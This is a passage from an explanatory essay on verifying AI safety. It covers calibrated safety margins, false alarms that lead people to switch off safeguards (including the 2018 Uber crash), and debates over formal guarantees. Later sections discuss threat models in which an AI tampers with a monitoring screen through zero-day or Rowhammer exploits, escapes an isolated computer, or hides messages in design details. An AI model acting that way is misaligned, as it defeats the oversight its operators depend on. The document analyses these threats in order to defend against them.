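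A designer can avoid dividing the allowance among steps by giving each run a single score, such as its largest error at any step. For a 5% failure rate, this needs only 19 runs, however many steps they have. But all steps then share one margin, so the first step gets a margin large enough for the last. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) also works with whole paths. It measures how far a robot departs from the path a simple model predicts, and tightens the constraints on new plans accordingly.

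### Different margins for different conditions

A single margin for all conditions can be too large in some and too small in others. Suppose the delivery van's model predicts stopping distances to within 1 metre on dry roads, but its errors on ice are spread evenly between 2 and 10 metres. If one trip in ten is icy, a margin that covers 95% of trips is 6 metres. That is six times what the van needs on dry roads, but too small on half of the icy trips.

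*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) instead adjusts the margin to the robot's state, its action and what its camera shows. For the van, this could mean a margin of about 1 metre on dry roads and 10 metres on ice, if the two look different on camera and the records include enough icy trips. The method's safety guarantee covers one step at a time.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan et al., 2026) uses conformal margins with a world model learned from camera images. The model compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how they will change. The researchers calibrate the size of an error bound whose shape depends on the state and action, and plan with a tube around the predicted path, as in the drone example. They also calibrate a classifier that recognises unsafe states, and they keep the tube close to the data. In one simulated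 task, a robot arm had to move a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres. In another, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle.

| Task | Planner | Safe runs | Runs that reached the goal | Safe runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | No safety constraint | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Cube | Constraint without a margin for model error | 31% | 86% | 28% |
| Cube | Constraint with a calibrated margin | 94% | 97% | 94% |
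| Rope | No safety constraint | 54% | 100% | 54% |
| Rope | Constraint without a margin for model error | 69% | 92% | 61% |
| Rope | Constraint with a calibrated margin | 100% | 89% | 89% |

The margin made both tasks much safer, but in the rope task it also kept the arms from reaching the goal in about one run in nine. The planner with calibrated margins ran only 35 times per task, so even 35 safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%. The guarantee also assumes that the model's errors while the planner is in control resemble those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues collected that data from randomised runs to make this more likely.

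### When the planner chooses the cases

A planner chooses its own actions, so the situations it encounters may differ from those in the recorded data even if the physics stays the same. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured this effect using a published world model and 192 recorded movements of real robot arms. They set a margin to cover 90% of the model's errors. They then resampled the recordings so that the calibration data contained mostly small movements and the test data mostly large ones, which the model predicted less well. Under the strongest shift, the margin covered only 55% of the errors.

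Mittal and Gupta restored coverage to 90.9% by weighting the calibration cases. If large movements are four times as common in use as in the records, for example, each recorded error from a large movement counts four times. The designer has to know or estimate how much more common they are, and weighting can't help with movements missing from the records. Weighting also wastes data. Under the strongest shift, 500 weighted cases carried about as much information as 73 ordinary ones. Capping the weights to reduce this waste lowered coverage to 83.8%.

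They created the shift by resampling, but a real planner may cause a worse one by exploiting the model's errors, as in offline reinforcement learning. If a planner compares 1,000 charging plans, and each has an independent 1% chance that the model underestimates its peak temperature by more than the margin, about ten plans will look much safer than they are. A plan picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of them, but the chance may be higher for the plan that looks best.

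The scenario approach does account for this kind of selection, which is why it needs more cases when the planner has more variables to adjust. But it assumes that the plan does not affect the uncertain conditions. The company can test a charging plan against last year's recorded demand only if the plan would not have changed that demand.

### When other people react

This assumption fails when people respond to the system. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an "endogenous distribution shift". When a robot becomes more cautious, the people around it move differently, so its old margins become unreliable.

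*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car's prediction ignored this reaction. A margin calibrated without interaction was meant to cover 90% of the pedestrian's actual paths but covered almost none of them. Recalibrating after each change to the car's plan also failed at first, because each margin was based on the pedestrian's reaction to the previous plan. Low coverage means the guarantee no longer holds, but it does not always mean collisions, since a pedestrian who leaves the predicted region may be moving out of the car's way.

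Their solution is to add an allowance for the reaction to the next plan. If $q_j$ is the margin calibrated under the current plan $\pi_j$, the next margin is

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\,\|\pi_{j+1} - \pi_j\|,$$

where $\beta$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the car's controls. The car starts with a margin that is known to be safe and reduces it gradually. Suppose the current margin is 2 metres, the latest data support 1 metre, and each metre of change in the margin can shift the pedestrian's path by up to 0.2 metres. The next margin is then 1.17 metres, because the last 0.17 covers the reaction to the change.

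This kept coverage at or above the target in the simulation, with a final margin of about 0.78 metres, compared with 0.54 for the methods that did not update their calibration. Conformal prediction does not provide $\beta$ or the safe starting margin, so the designer must supply both. None of the methods led to collisions in the team's second simulation, in which a quadcopter flew among five others. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had all learned to avoid collisions themselves.

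### Margins that keep adjusting

Adaptive methods do not assume that new cases resemble old ones. They adjust the margin as results come in, an idea that Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). In a simple version, the margin $m_t$ for night $t$ changes by the rule

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\,(e_t - \epsilon),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the temperature exceeded the prediction by more than the margin and 0 if it did not, $\epsilon$ is the target rate of such misses, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 1% and a step of 1 degree, each miss widens the margin by 0.99 degrees and each successful night narrows it by 0.01.

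Adding up these changes over $T$ nights gives

$$\text{number of misses} = \epsilon T + \frac{m_{T+1} - m_1}{\eta}.$$

Suppose errors never exceed 10 degrees. The margin then cannot rise above 11, because no miss can happen once it reaches 10. If it starts at 4, there can be at most 17 misses in 1,000 nights, and over a longer period the rate approaches 1%. This holds even if the weather changes or the owners try to defeat the prediction. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) applies the same idea to decisions, for example by adjusting how boldly a robot moves instead of the size of its margin. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) gives a similar bound on the average loss for such controllers.

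The bound applies only to the average, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal coverage. Seven of the 17 misses could come on the first seven nights. That may be acceptable if each miss only warms the transformer slightly. But if a miss burns it out, the damage is done before the margin can widen, and there may be no later nights to bring the average down. The rule also keeps narrowing the margin as long as there are no misses, which gradually makes a first miss more likely.

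A designer can reduce this danger by counting harmless prediction errors as misses and keeping a separate, fixed margin against serious harm. But data can justify the fixed margin only if there are enough cases. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions a day, any of which could destroy the transformer, and the residents accept a 1% chance of this in a year. If that risk is divided equally among the year's decisions, each is allowed a chance of about one in 36.5 million, so the designer needs about 36.5 million calibration cases. Scoring each year as a single case would reduce this to 99 cases, but each would take a year to collect.

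## False alarms and operators who switch safety systems off

When a designer has too few cases to justify a narrow margin, the cautious choice is a wide one, and the verifier then refuses many safe actions. If people can override these refusals or turn the verifier off, a more conservative model may lead to more harm than a less conservative one.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

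Suppose an AI system proposes a million actions, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous. A checker raises an alarm for 99% of the dangerous actions, but also for 1% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about 1%. If $p$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $h$ the share of those that the checker flags and $f$ the share of safe actions that it flags, then

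$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Most of the alarms are false because dangerous actions are rare. Even if a checker caught all 100 dangerous actions, 99% of its alarms would be false if it also flagged 1% of the safe ones. For half of the alarms to be true, $f$, the fraction of safe actions flagged, would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Widening a world model that is already sound raises $f$, because every extra refusal blocks a safe action.

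A looser checker might catch only 90 of the 100 dangerous actions but wrongly flag only one safe action in 10,000, so nearly half of its alarms would be true. If everyone leaves both checkers on and acts on every alarm, the strict one lets through one dangerous action per million actions and the looser one lets through ten. But a user who turns the strict checker off lets through all 100. If more than about 9% of users do so, and nobody turns the looser one off, the strict checker lets through more dangerous actions overall.

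In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation. They name false alarms as a common cause, and say these often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. The opposite error is misuse, which means relying on automation too much. Even a safety filter that corrects commands automatically can be disused, because its owner can remove it.

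### Experiments with unreliable alarms

People often respond to alarms at about the rate at which the alarms are true, a pattern called probability matching. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, and the rest responded to all the alarms or to none. The alarms also differed in urgency, but this changed the response rates only modestly.

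Probability matching is a poor strategy if the alarm is the only information available. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% is right 62.5% of the time. When 25% are true, responding to every alarm is still worthwhile if missing a real danger is more than three times as bad as responding needlessly. The students never faced alarms that were true only 1% of the time, but if people matched that rate too, they would respond to about one of the strict checker's 99 true alarms.

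Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms with misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure. One group had no aid, one had an alarm that was always right, and two had alarms that were right on 48 of the 80 trials. The experimenters told these last two groups which kind of error to expect. One group's alarm caught every failure but sounded on 32 trials without a failure, while the other's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

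| Alarm | Average time to respond to a failure | Ability to tell failures from normal trials ($d'$, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| 32 misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

Students who got false alarms did worse than those with no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but they were slower, probably because they checked the gauge before responding. They also agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

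False alarms also affected what people did when the alarm was silent. Because this alarm never missed a failure, the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But they tracked the target with the joystick less accurately than the group whose alarm was always right, which suggests that they kept watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system, even when it is silent.

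The researchers chose which alarms each group heard, so the comparison is good evidence that the false alarms caused the slower responses. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Each group had only eight students, one of whom the researchers excluded for unusually poor tracking, and failures occurred on half of the trials instead of once in 10,000 actions.

Other experiments show that the right balance between false alarms and misses depends on the task. In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, Bliss and Acton gave 70 people in a driving simulator collision alarms that were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and the drivers swerved more effectively when the alarms were more reliable. But in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did better on their main flying task as a traffic alert became more prone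 to false alarms, although they complied with it less. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that some extra false alarms can be worthwhile because misses have serious consequences. They also note that people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better without it.

### Hospital monitors

Intensive care units have far more alarms than these experiments did. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that monitors in five units with 77 beds at a San Francisco hospital produced 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in 31 days. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

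Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 audible alarms about heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

| Alarm | Number examined | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause in heartbeat | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 97% |

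One patient produced 45% of these alarms. Most electrodes picked up only a weak signal from this patient's heart, so the monitor kept missing beats, although one electrode's signal was strong enough to count them. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

A true alarm may also need no response. The monitors gave 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes, all life-threatening, lasted 30 seconds, the threshold for drug treatment in the guideline Drew and colleagues used.

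Other hospitals have similar problems. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a children's unit where staff recorded 2,176 alarms in a week. They classed 68% as false and another 26% as the result of their own handling of the patient or equipment. About 5% changed the treatment. Alarms also come from devices other than monitors. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms in 40 hours in a Brazilian coronary care unit, 199 of them from pumps, ventilators and other equipment. Even if each manufacturer chooses a reasonable margin for its own device, the nurse hears the alarms from all of them.

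These studies count alarms, so they cannot show how staff responded or whether the false alarms harmed anyone. Some evidence of harm comes from investigations of individual deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a case that became public in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. None of the staff on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* also cites research in which nurses ignored alarms or turned them off inappropriately. Investigations of individual deaths cannot show how many patients the same alarms saved.

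### Air traffic controllers

Frequent false alarms do not always make people respond less. American air traffic controllers get an alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records to study 497 of these alerts at five facilities, and classed 47% as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there did not come too close together more often.

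The controllers were already watching the traffic and often acted before the alert came. The alert was a backup to their own judgement, so losing trust in it may have mattered little. A person supervising an AI system may have no independent view of what it is about to do.

The study used real controllers and real traffic, so it is more realistic than an experiment on students. However, it did not randomly assign false-alert rates to the facilities. Those with more false alerts may also have had more experienced controllers or easier traffic, which could hide an effect of false alerts. A modest effect would also be hard to detect with only five facilities.

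False alerts can be even more common than this. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at facilities of the same type were nuisances. The estimate relied partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it could count some true alerts that controllers ignored as nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) avoids this problem by having experts review each alert. In 11 months of records from a West African system, the experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false.

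### The 2018 Uber crash

Designers can also respond to false alarms by weakening the safety system before anyone uses it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it took until 1.2 seconds before the impact to predict that she would be in the car's path.

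By then, the car could avoid Herzberg only by braking harder than Uber's software allowed. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if this could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. It planned to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

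The operator was supposed to be the main protection in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown operators' inattention. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

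The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the board's preliminary explanation that emergency braking was off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." According to the final report, Uber suppressed its own braking because of false alarms, but disabled Volvo's because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Only Uber's suppression of its own braking is therefore an example of people weakening a safeguard because of false alarms.

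The one-second delay was probably not the main reason Herzberg died. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit, braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Braking at the permitted maximum immediately would have reduced it to below 20 mph. Recognising the emergency earlier would have helped much more. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's own system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

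After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both braking systems could work together. It also improved its predictions of pedestrians, gradually removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from an earlier limit of 45 mph, so this does not show that Uber could have removed the delay safely in 2018. Unnecessary hard braking can also cause crashes. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the report does not give the number that followed a false alarm.

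### Asking a person to approve an AI agent's actions

Some AI agents ask for permission before taking actions such as deleting a file or sending a message. If an agent asked about every action and one in 10,000 was dangerous, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99.99% of its requests. If it asked only when the strict checker raised an alarm, that reviewer would approve about 99%. A careful reviewer would therefore have a high approval rate, as would one who approved everything without reading it.

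An evaluator could tell the two apart by adding harmless versions of dangerous requests and measuring how many the reviewer refuses. The share of dangerous requests the reviewer approves matters more than the overall approval rate. Wickens and colleagues likewise looked separately at how the controllers responded to true alerts.

Careful review also takes time. At 30 seconds per alarm, reviewing the strict checker's 10,098 alarms would take about 84 hours, or 51 minutes for each dangerous action found. The looser checker's 190 alarms would take about an hour and a half. A user with a deadline may decide that 84 hours is too long and let the agent act without asking, even if the user has nothing against safety. If the agent refuses outright instead of asking, the user may switch to a less restricted agent for the same reason.

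Letting the agent run without approval can seem safe for a long time. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a user has about a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 1,000. The user then has little reason to turn the checker back on, although the risk of each action has not changed.

### Better alarms and better information

The surest remedy is to remove the causes of false alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat whose monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate averaged 130–135 beats per minute, just above the alarm limit of 130, so they suggest that a nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the repeated rhythm alarm into a silent message. They also recommend that monitors count heartbeats from every available electrode, which would help patients like the one who produced 45% of the alarms they examined.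 This would remove false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive to real emergencies.

Waiting briefly before sounding an alarm can also help. One cardiac unit had 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart's electrical signal that can indicate poor blood supply. Doctors look for a change that lasts at least a minute, but 91% of the alarms ended sooner. A one-minute delay would remove most of them, but staff would hear the rest a minute later. Uber's delay followed the same idea, but the car had only 1.2 seconds left before the crash. How long a system can wait for more evidence depends on how soon harm could occur.

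A second check can make alarms much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose another checker with the same error rates examines every action that the strict checker flags, and the person sees an alarm only if both flag the action. Out of a million actions, this leaves about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones. Together, the two checkers miss about two dangerous actions instead of one. A second copy of the same AI system would probably not be independent enough.

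Graded alerts are meant to show people how likely or serious a danger is, so that they can respond quickly to the worst ones. But in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, three levels of alert worked no better than two. Extra levels add information only if the system can distinguish likely dangers from unlikely ones, so dividing alarms into three colours will not help the user if the checker gives nearly every action the same estimated risk.

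Laboratory studies more strongly support letting people check an alarm against the underlying information. This can greatly reduce how much false alarms affect people's responses, even when checking takes effort, but the benefit depends on how busy they are. A verifier could show the user the counterexample that led it to refuse an action. For the power line to the hospital, this might be "the line overloads if its capacity is below 60 MW". An engineer can check that claim, but if the message is only "unsafe", they must either obey it or override it blindly.

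### When overriding is correct

People can override many alarms and still heed most of the true ones. Dixon and colleagues' students overrode 65% of the false alarms but only 7% of the true ones, so about 88% of their overrides were correct. But someone who overrode every alarm from the strict checker would be right 99% of the time and would let through every dangerous action the checker had caught. Designers therefore need to know what share of true alarms people override, as well as how often an override is correct.

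Overriding a refusal can also be the safer choice. If an engineer has just tested the hospital's power line and found it can carry the load, obeying a refusal based on the old model would leave the patients without power. Adding the test result to the model would make further overrides unnecessary, and the verifier would still refuse loads above the tested capacity.

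## Whether the tradeoff is fatal in open environments

An engineer who has just tested the hospital's power line knows exactly which fact to add to the model. In an open environment, nobody can list the relevant events and actors in advance, so nobody knows what the model lacks. Several critics think this makes useful guarantees impossible there. Each of them supplies part of the following argument:

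1. In an open environment, no set of models that anyone can list is sure to contain the true one.
2. A set wide enough to be safe against this includes models in which any useful action does harm.
3. Narrowing the set without losing the true model takes about as much understanding of the world as the AI system has.
4. Guarantees in such an environment are therefore either vacuous or unsound.

### Unknown parts of the world

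Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing library that about a million developers use, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. In his view, even after a system is proved safe relative to a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers work directly on what could go wrong and why. That also requires a list of dangers, which may be incomplete, but nobody claims that such a list proves safety.

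Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of how AI systems behave in the physical world over short periods. Omohundro replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity give physicists complete laws for everything in everyday experience.

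Even if Omohundro is right, a verifier can rarely use those laws directly. In a comment on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains an early version of Dalrymple's plan, someone with years of experience in quantum chemistry wrote that simulating how quantum mechanics affects the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide takes days on hundreds of processor cores. A cubic metre contains $10^{27}$ such cubes. Engineers therefore use simpler models that they have checked against measurements under particular conditions, and build in extra strength to cover effects they can't model. This works well for a transformer, but it does not produce a single model that is sound for everything an AI system might do.

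### When a wide model forbids everything

Adding models to the uncertainty set can only shrink the certified set, but the critics make the stronger claim that nothing useful will remain. Dalrymple agrees that the approach's most likely failure is a system that does nothing, but he thinks people could specify some ambitious tasks without causing this. His example is robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and talk to people only through a highly structured script.

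The robots can act because their specification is narrow. If it forbade any harm to anyone at any time, they could do nothing, since in some conceivable model a panel starts a fire ten years later. That fire doesn't violate a specification that covers only harm to animals and structures during the installation. A narrow specification can therefore leave useful actions available even when the set of models is wide, but it also permits any harm it doesn't cover.

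Dalrymple suggested limiting the risk to, for example, one catastrophe per millennium. Joe Collman, who debated this with Dalrymple, objected that most ways of meeting such a limit might still be highly undesirable, because the specification would not capture everything people care about. Dalrymple also suggested a fail-safe in which the system's goals cover only a limited period. Collman asked whether that would give up any guarantee about what happens afterwards.

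### Harmful code and safe code

Fabien Roger gave an example of how much a world model might have to cover. Suppose someone wants a screen that reliably shows which program an AI system is running on their computer. The AI might tamper with the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers don't know about. Roger asked whether the world model would have to include every zero-day, or whether a simple model could output "maybe a zero-day" whenever the AI did something unfamiliar.

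A commenter on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues used the example of zero-days to argue that conservatism gains little. A model that cannot distinguish zero-days from safe code would have to block all code, and one that can probably needs nearly as much intelligence as the AI.

The first of these claims is correct. If a harmful program and a safe one look identical in the model, the verifier predicts the same outcomes for both, so it must pass both or refuse both. To be sound, it must refuse both.

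The second claim doesn't follow, because the verifier only has to recognise enough safe programs, not classify every program correctly. For example, if the AI could write any of 1,000 programs for some task and 990 of them are safe, the verifier doesn't have to recognise all 990.

| What the model can recognise | Safe programs passed | Harmful programs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because all programs look alike | 0 | 0 |
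| Programs that only calculate with the data they receive and cannot reach the screen, files or network | 300 | 0 |
| Every harmful program | 990 | 0 |

The simple check in the second row doesn't require knowing about zero-days in the screen's software, and it is good enough if any of the 300 programs does the task. The AI can also aim for those programs. In the discussion of the Bold Plan, someone suggested penalising the AI during training whenever the world model can't rule out an exploit, to teach the AI to choose actions that are easier to verify. Roger agreed that it seems easier to show that one action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw than to show that the computer has none. But he doubted that any foreseeable method could do this for useful actions without too many false alarms. The world model would also have to include the hardware, or a program could get around the check with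 an attack like Rowhammer.

The problem is much harder if the program has to affect other people's machines. A commenter who sided with Dickson against Omohundro imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to an old database server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. The verifier does not have the code of every server the program might contact. Forbidding all requests would be safe, but a program that books flights has to send them. The commenter thought people could eventually prove that a program does what its designers intend. Proving that it threatens nothing else would mean first writing down every way the rest of the world could come to harm.

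### Predicting only what matters for safety

Skalse replied to the first commenter that the world model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, and only for the outputs the AI may produce. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable, given some assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate.

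He also used chess to show that a verifier can know less than the AI it checks. Learning the rules of chess is much easier than learning to play well. A verifier with a model of the rules could prove that a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves, whatever its opponent does, while human testers could only try the strategies they thought of.

The commenter answered that safety variables can depend on anything else in the world. He compared Skalse's proposal to asking for a system that predicts only the lower-case text of scientific papers, which is just as hard as predicting text in general even though it sounds narrower.

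Who is right depends on whether something limits the influence of everything else. Let $a$ be the action, $z$ everything the model does not predict, and $g(a,z)$ the variable that matters for safety. The verifier can pass the action if

$$\max_z\, g(a,z) \le \ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the safe limit. It doesn't have to predict $z$ if $g$ stays below the limit for every value of $z$.

For example, the load on the hospital's power line depends on the weather, the price of electricity and what the staff switch on. A circuit breaker that trips at 90 MW keeps the load below that level whatever the cause. If the breaker is reliable and the line can carry 90 MW, the verifier can prove that the line is safe without predicting any of these. But if the specification also requires that the patients keep power, the verifier has to predict whether the breaker will trip, which depends on all three.

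Skalse accepted that some complex safety properties would probably require a very capable world model. He hopes for models that are narrow but deep, such as a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. The commenter's remaining question was whether such a model could check any interesting cases that existing tools cannot. Examples from cryptography and bridge design don't answer this, because existing tools can already check them.

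### Restricting the domain

Advocates can avoid much of the argument by not using the method in open environments. Ammann excludes chatbots and problems that depend on individual people's behaviour. She also restricts the method to AI systems that are too dangerous for current safety methods but cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Limiting capability in this way concedes the critics' point about more capable systems, which could find possibilities that the verifier's model lacks.

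Even in a narrow domain, an AI system's answers reach people, and a malicious system could hide a message in the unimportant details of an engineering design that meets its specification. Ammann suggests having the verifier prove that the design is both safe and the only correct solution. The AI could then choose only between giving the answer and declining, which conveys at most one bit of information. If uniqueness is too strict a requirement, the verifier could limit the number of acceptable answers. A choice among 1,024 answers could carry up to 10 bits.

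Most design problems have many acceptable solutions, so the specification would need a rule for picking one, such as the cheapest. Proving that no cheaper design exists can be far harder than proving that a design is safe.

One reader asked what share of economically valuable work these restrictions would still allow. Ammann expects each application to be fairly narrow, but thinks the same process could produce many of them, for electricity grids, supply chains and research. Nobody has shown that these applications together would exceed the 5% of AI's economic value that Dalrymple's strategy requires.

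Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but dangerous general-purpose AI to argue that it is necessary. Proving that a grid controller is safe does nothing to make a general-purpose agent safe elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that restrictions on AI would last. Someone could turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying out each answer.

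Ammann responds that narrow applications could still reduce the danger from other systems. Verified software in power stations and hospitals, for example, would leave a hostile AI fewer flaws to exploit. This would limit some of the harm an unverified agent could do, but it would not provide any guarantee about the agent itself.

### Making the environment predictable

Omohundro would change the environment to make safety easier to prove. He points out that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. Chip makers already follow design rules that give strong assurance that their chips will work. A circuit breaker is a simple example, because it protects an electrical line without anyone having to predict demand.

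Design rules may fail against an intelligent opponent. Another commenter argued that the rules for bridges work because their designers want the bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow the rules and exploit whatever the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice is probably not robust against powerful adversaries. He wants proofs against every attack available to a given class of adversaries, but someone must specify that class, which brings back the problem of an incomplete list.

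They also discussed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 when a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. One participant asked at what level of detail anyone could have proved that the ship would keep power. A model based on fundamental physics would be impossible to compute, a circuit diagram leaves out the possibility that the power source fails, and no level in between is obviously right.

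Omohundro replied that engineers cannot prevent all physical failures, but can bound their probability and limit the damage. For example, the ship could have had an anchor that drops automatically when its systems fail. He would also use tamper-proof records of each part's manufacture and maintenance. The guarantee then depends on factories, suppliers and maintenance crews as well as the ship's design. Omohundro's long-term plan requires every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure. He acknowledges that an AI hiding outside that infrastructure could be a huge problem in the meantime.

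A computer cut off from the internet should be one of the easiest environments to control. Skalse gives the rule that the AI never communicates outside a trusted channel as an example of one that might need only a simple world model. But a safety proof that assumes the computer is isolated guarantees nothing if the AI finds a way out. Trying to prove the isolation might expose the weakness, but only if the world model includes the route the AI would use.

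### Assumptions that every method makes

Ammann also argues that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. People who rely on testing, for example, assume that the system will behave in use as it did in the tests. She says it is not clear that her approach needs more assumptions, or more doubtful ones, than the others. To build a formal model, people at least have to write their assumptions down, so that others can dispute them.

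Under this reply, the guarantee is conditional. One researcher who works on the approach said that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer if the method is only one imperfect layer of protection among several. A conditional proof can also do harm that ordinary testing does not if people mistake it for an unconditional one and remove other safeguards.

Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring a system while it runs, but says this would be pointless if its designers had a guarantee. That objection works against an unconditional guarantee, but if the proof depends on the transformer staying below 60 degrees, measuring the temperature is a sensible way to check that the proof still applies. However, a monitor cannot check assumptions that nobody has noticed, and these are the critics' main concern in an open environment.

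### Driving among other people

Driving is a good test of whether the tradeoff is fatal, because cars share an open environment with people whom nobody can predict. On an ordinary two-way road, an oncoming driver could swerve into a car's path at any moment. Under a model that allows for this, the car is not safe at any speed, or even parked at the roadside. But a designer who rules out too much risks repeating the mistake of Uber's software, which did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

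Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. The rules assume only that other people behave reasonably. They require that the car never cause a collision, but another driver may still cause one. If all drivers followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

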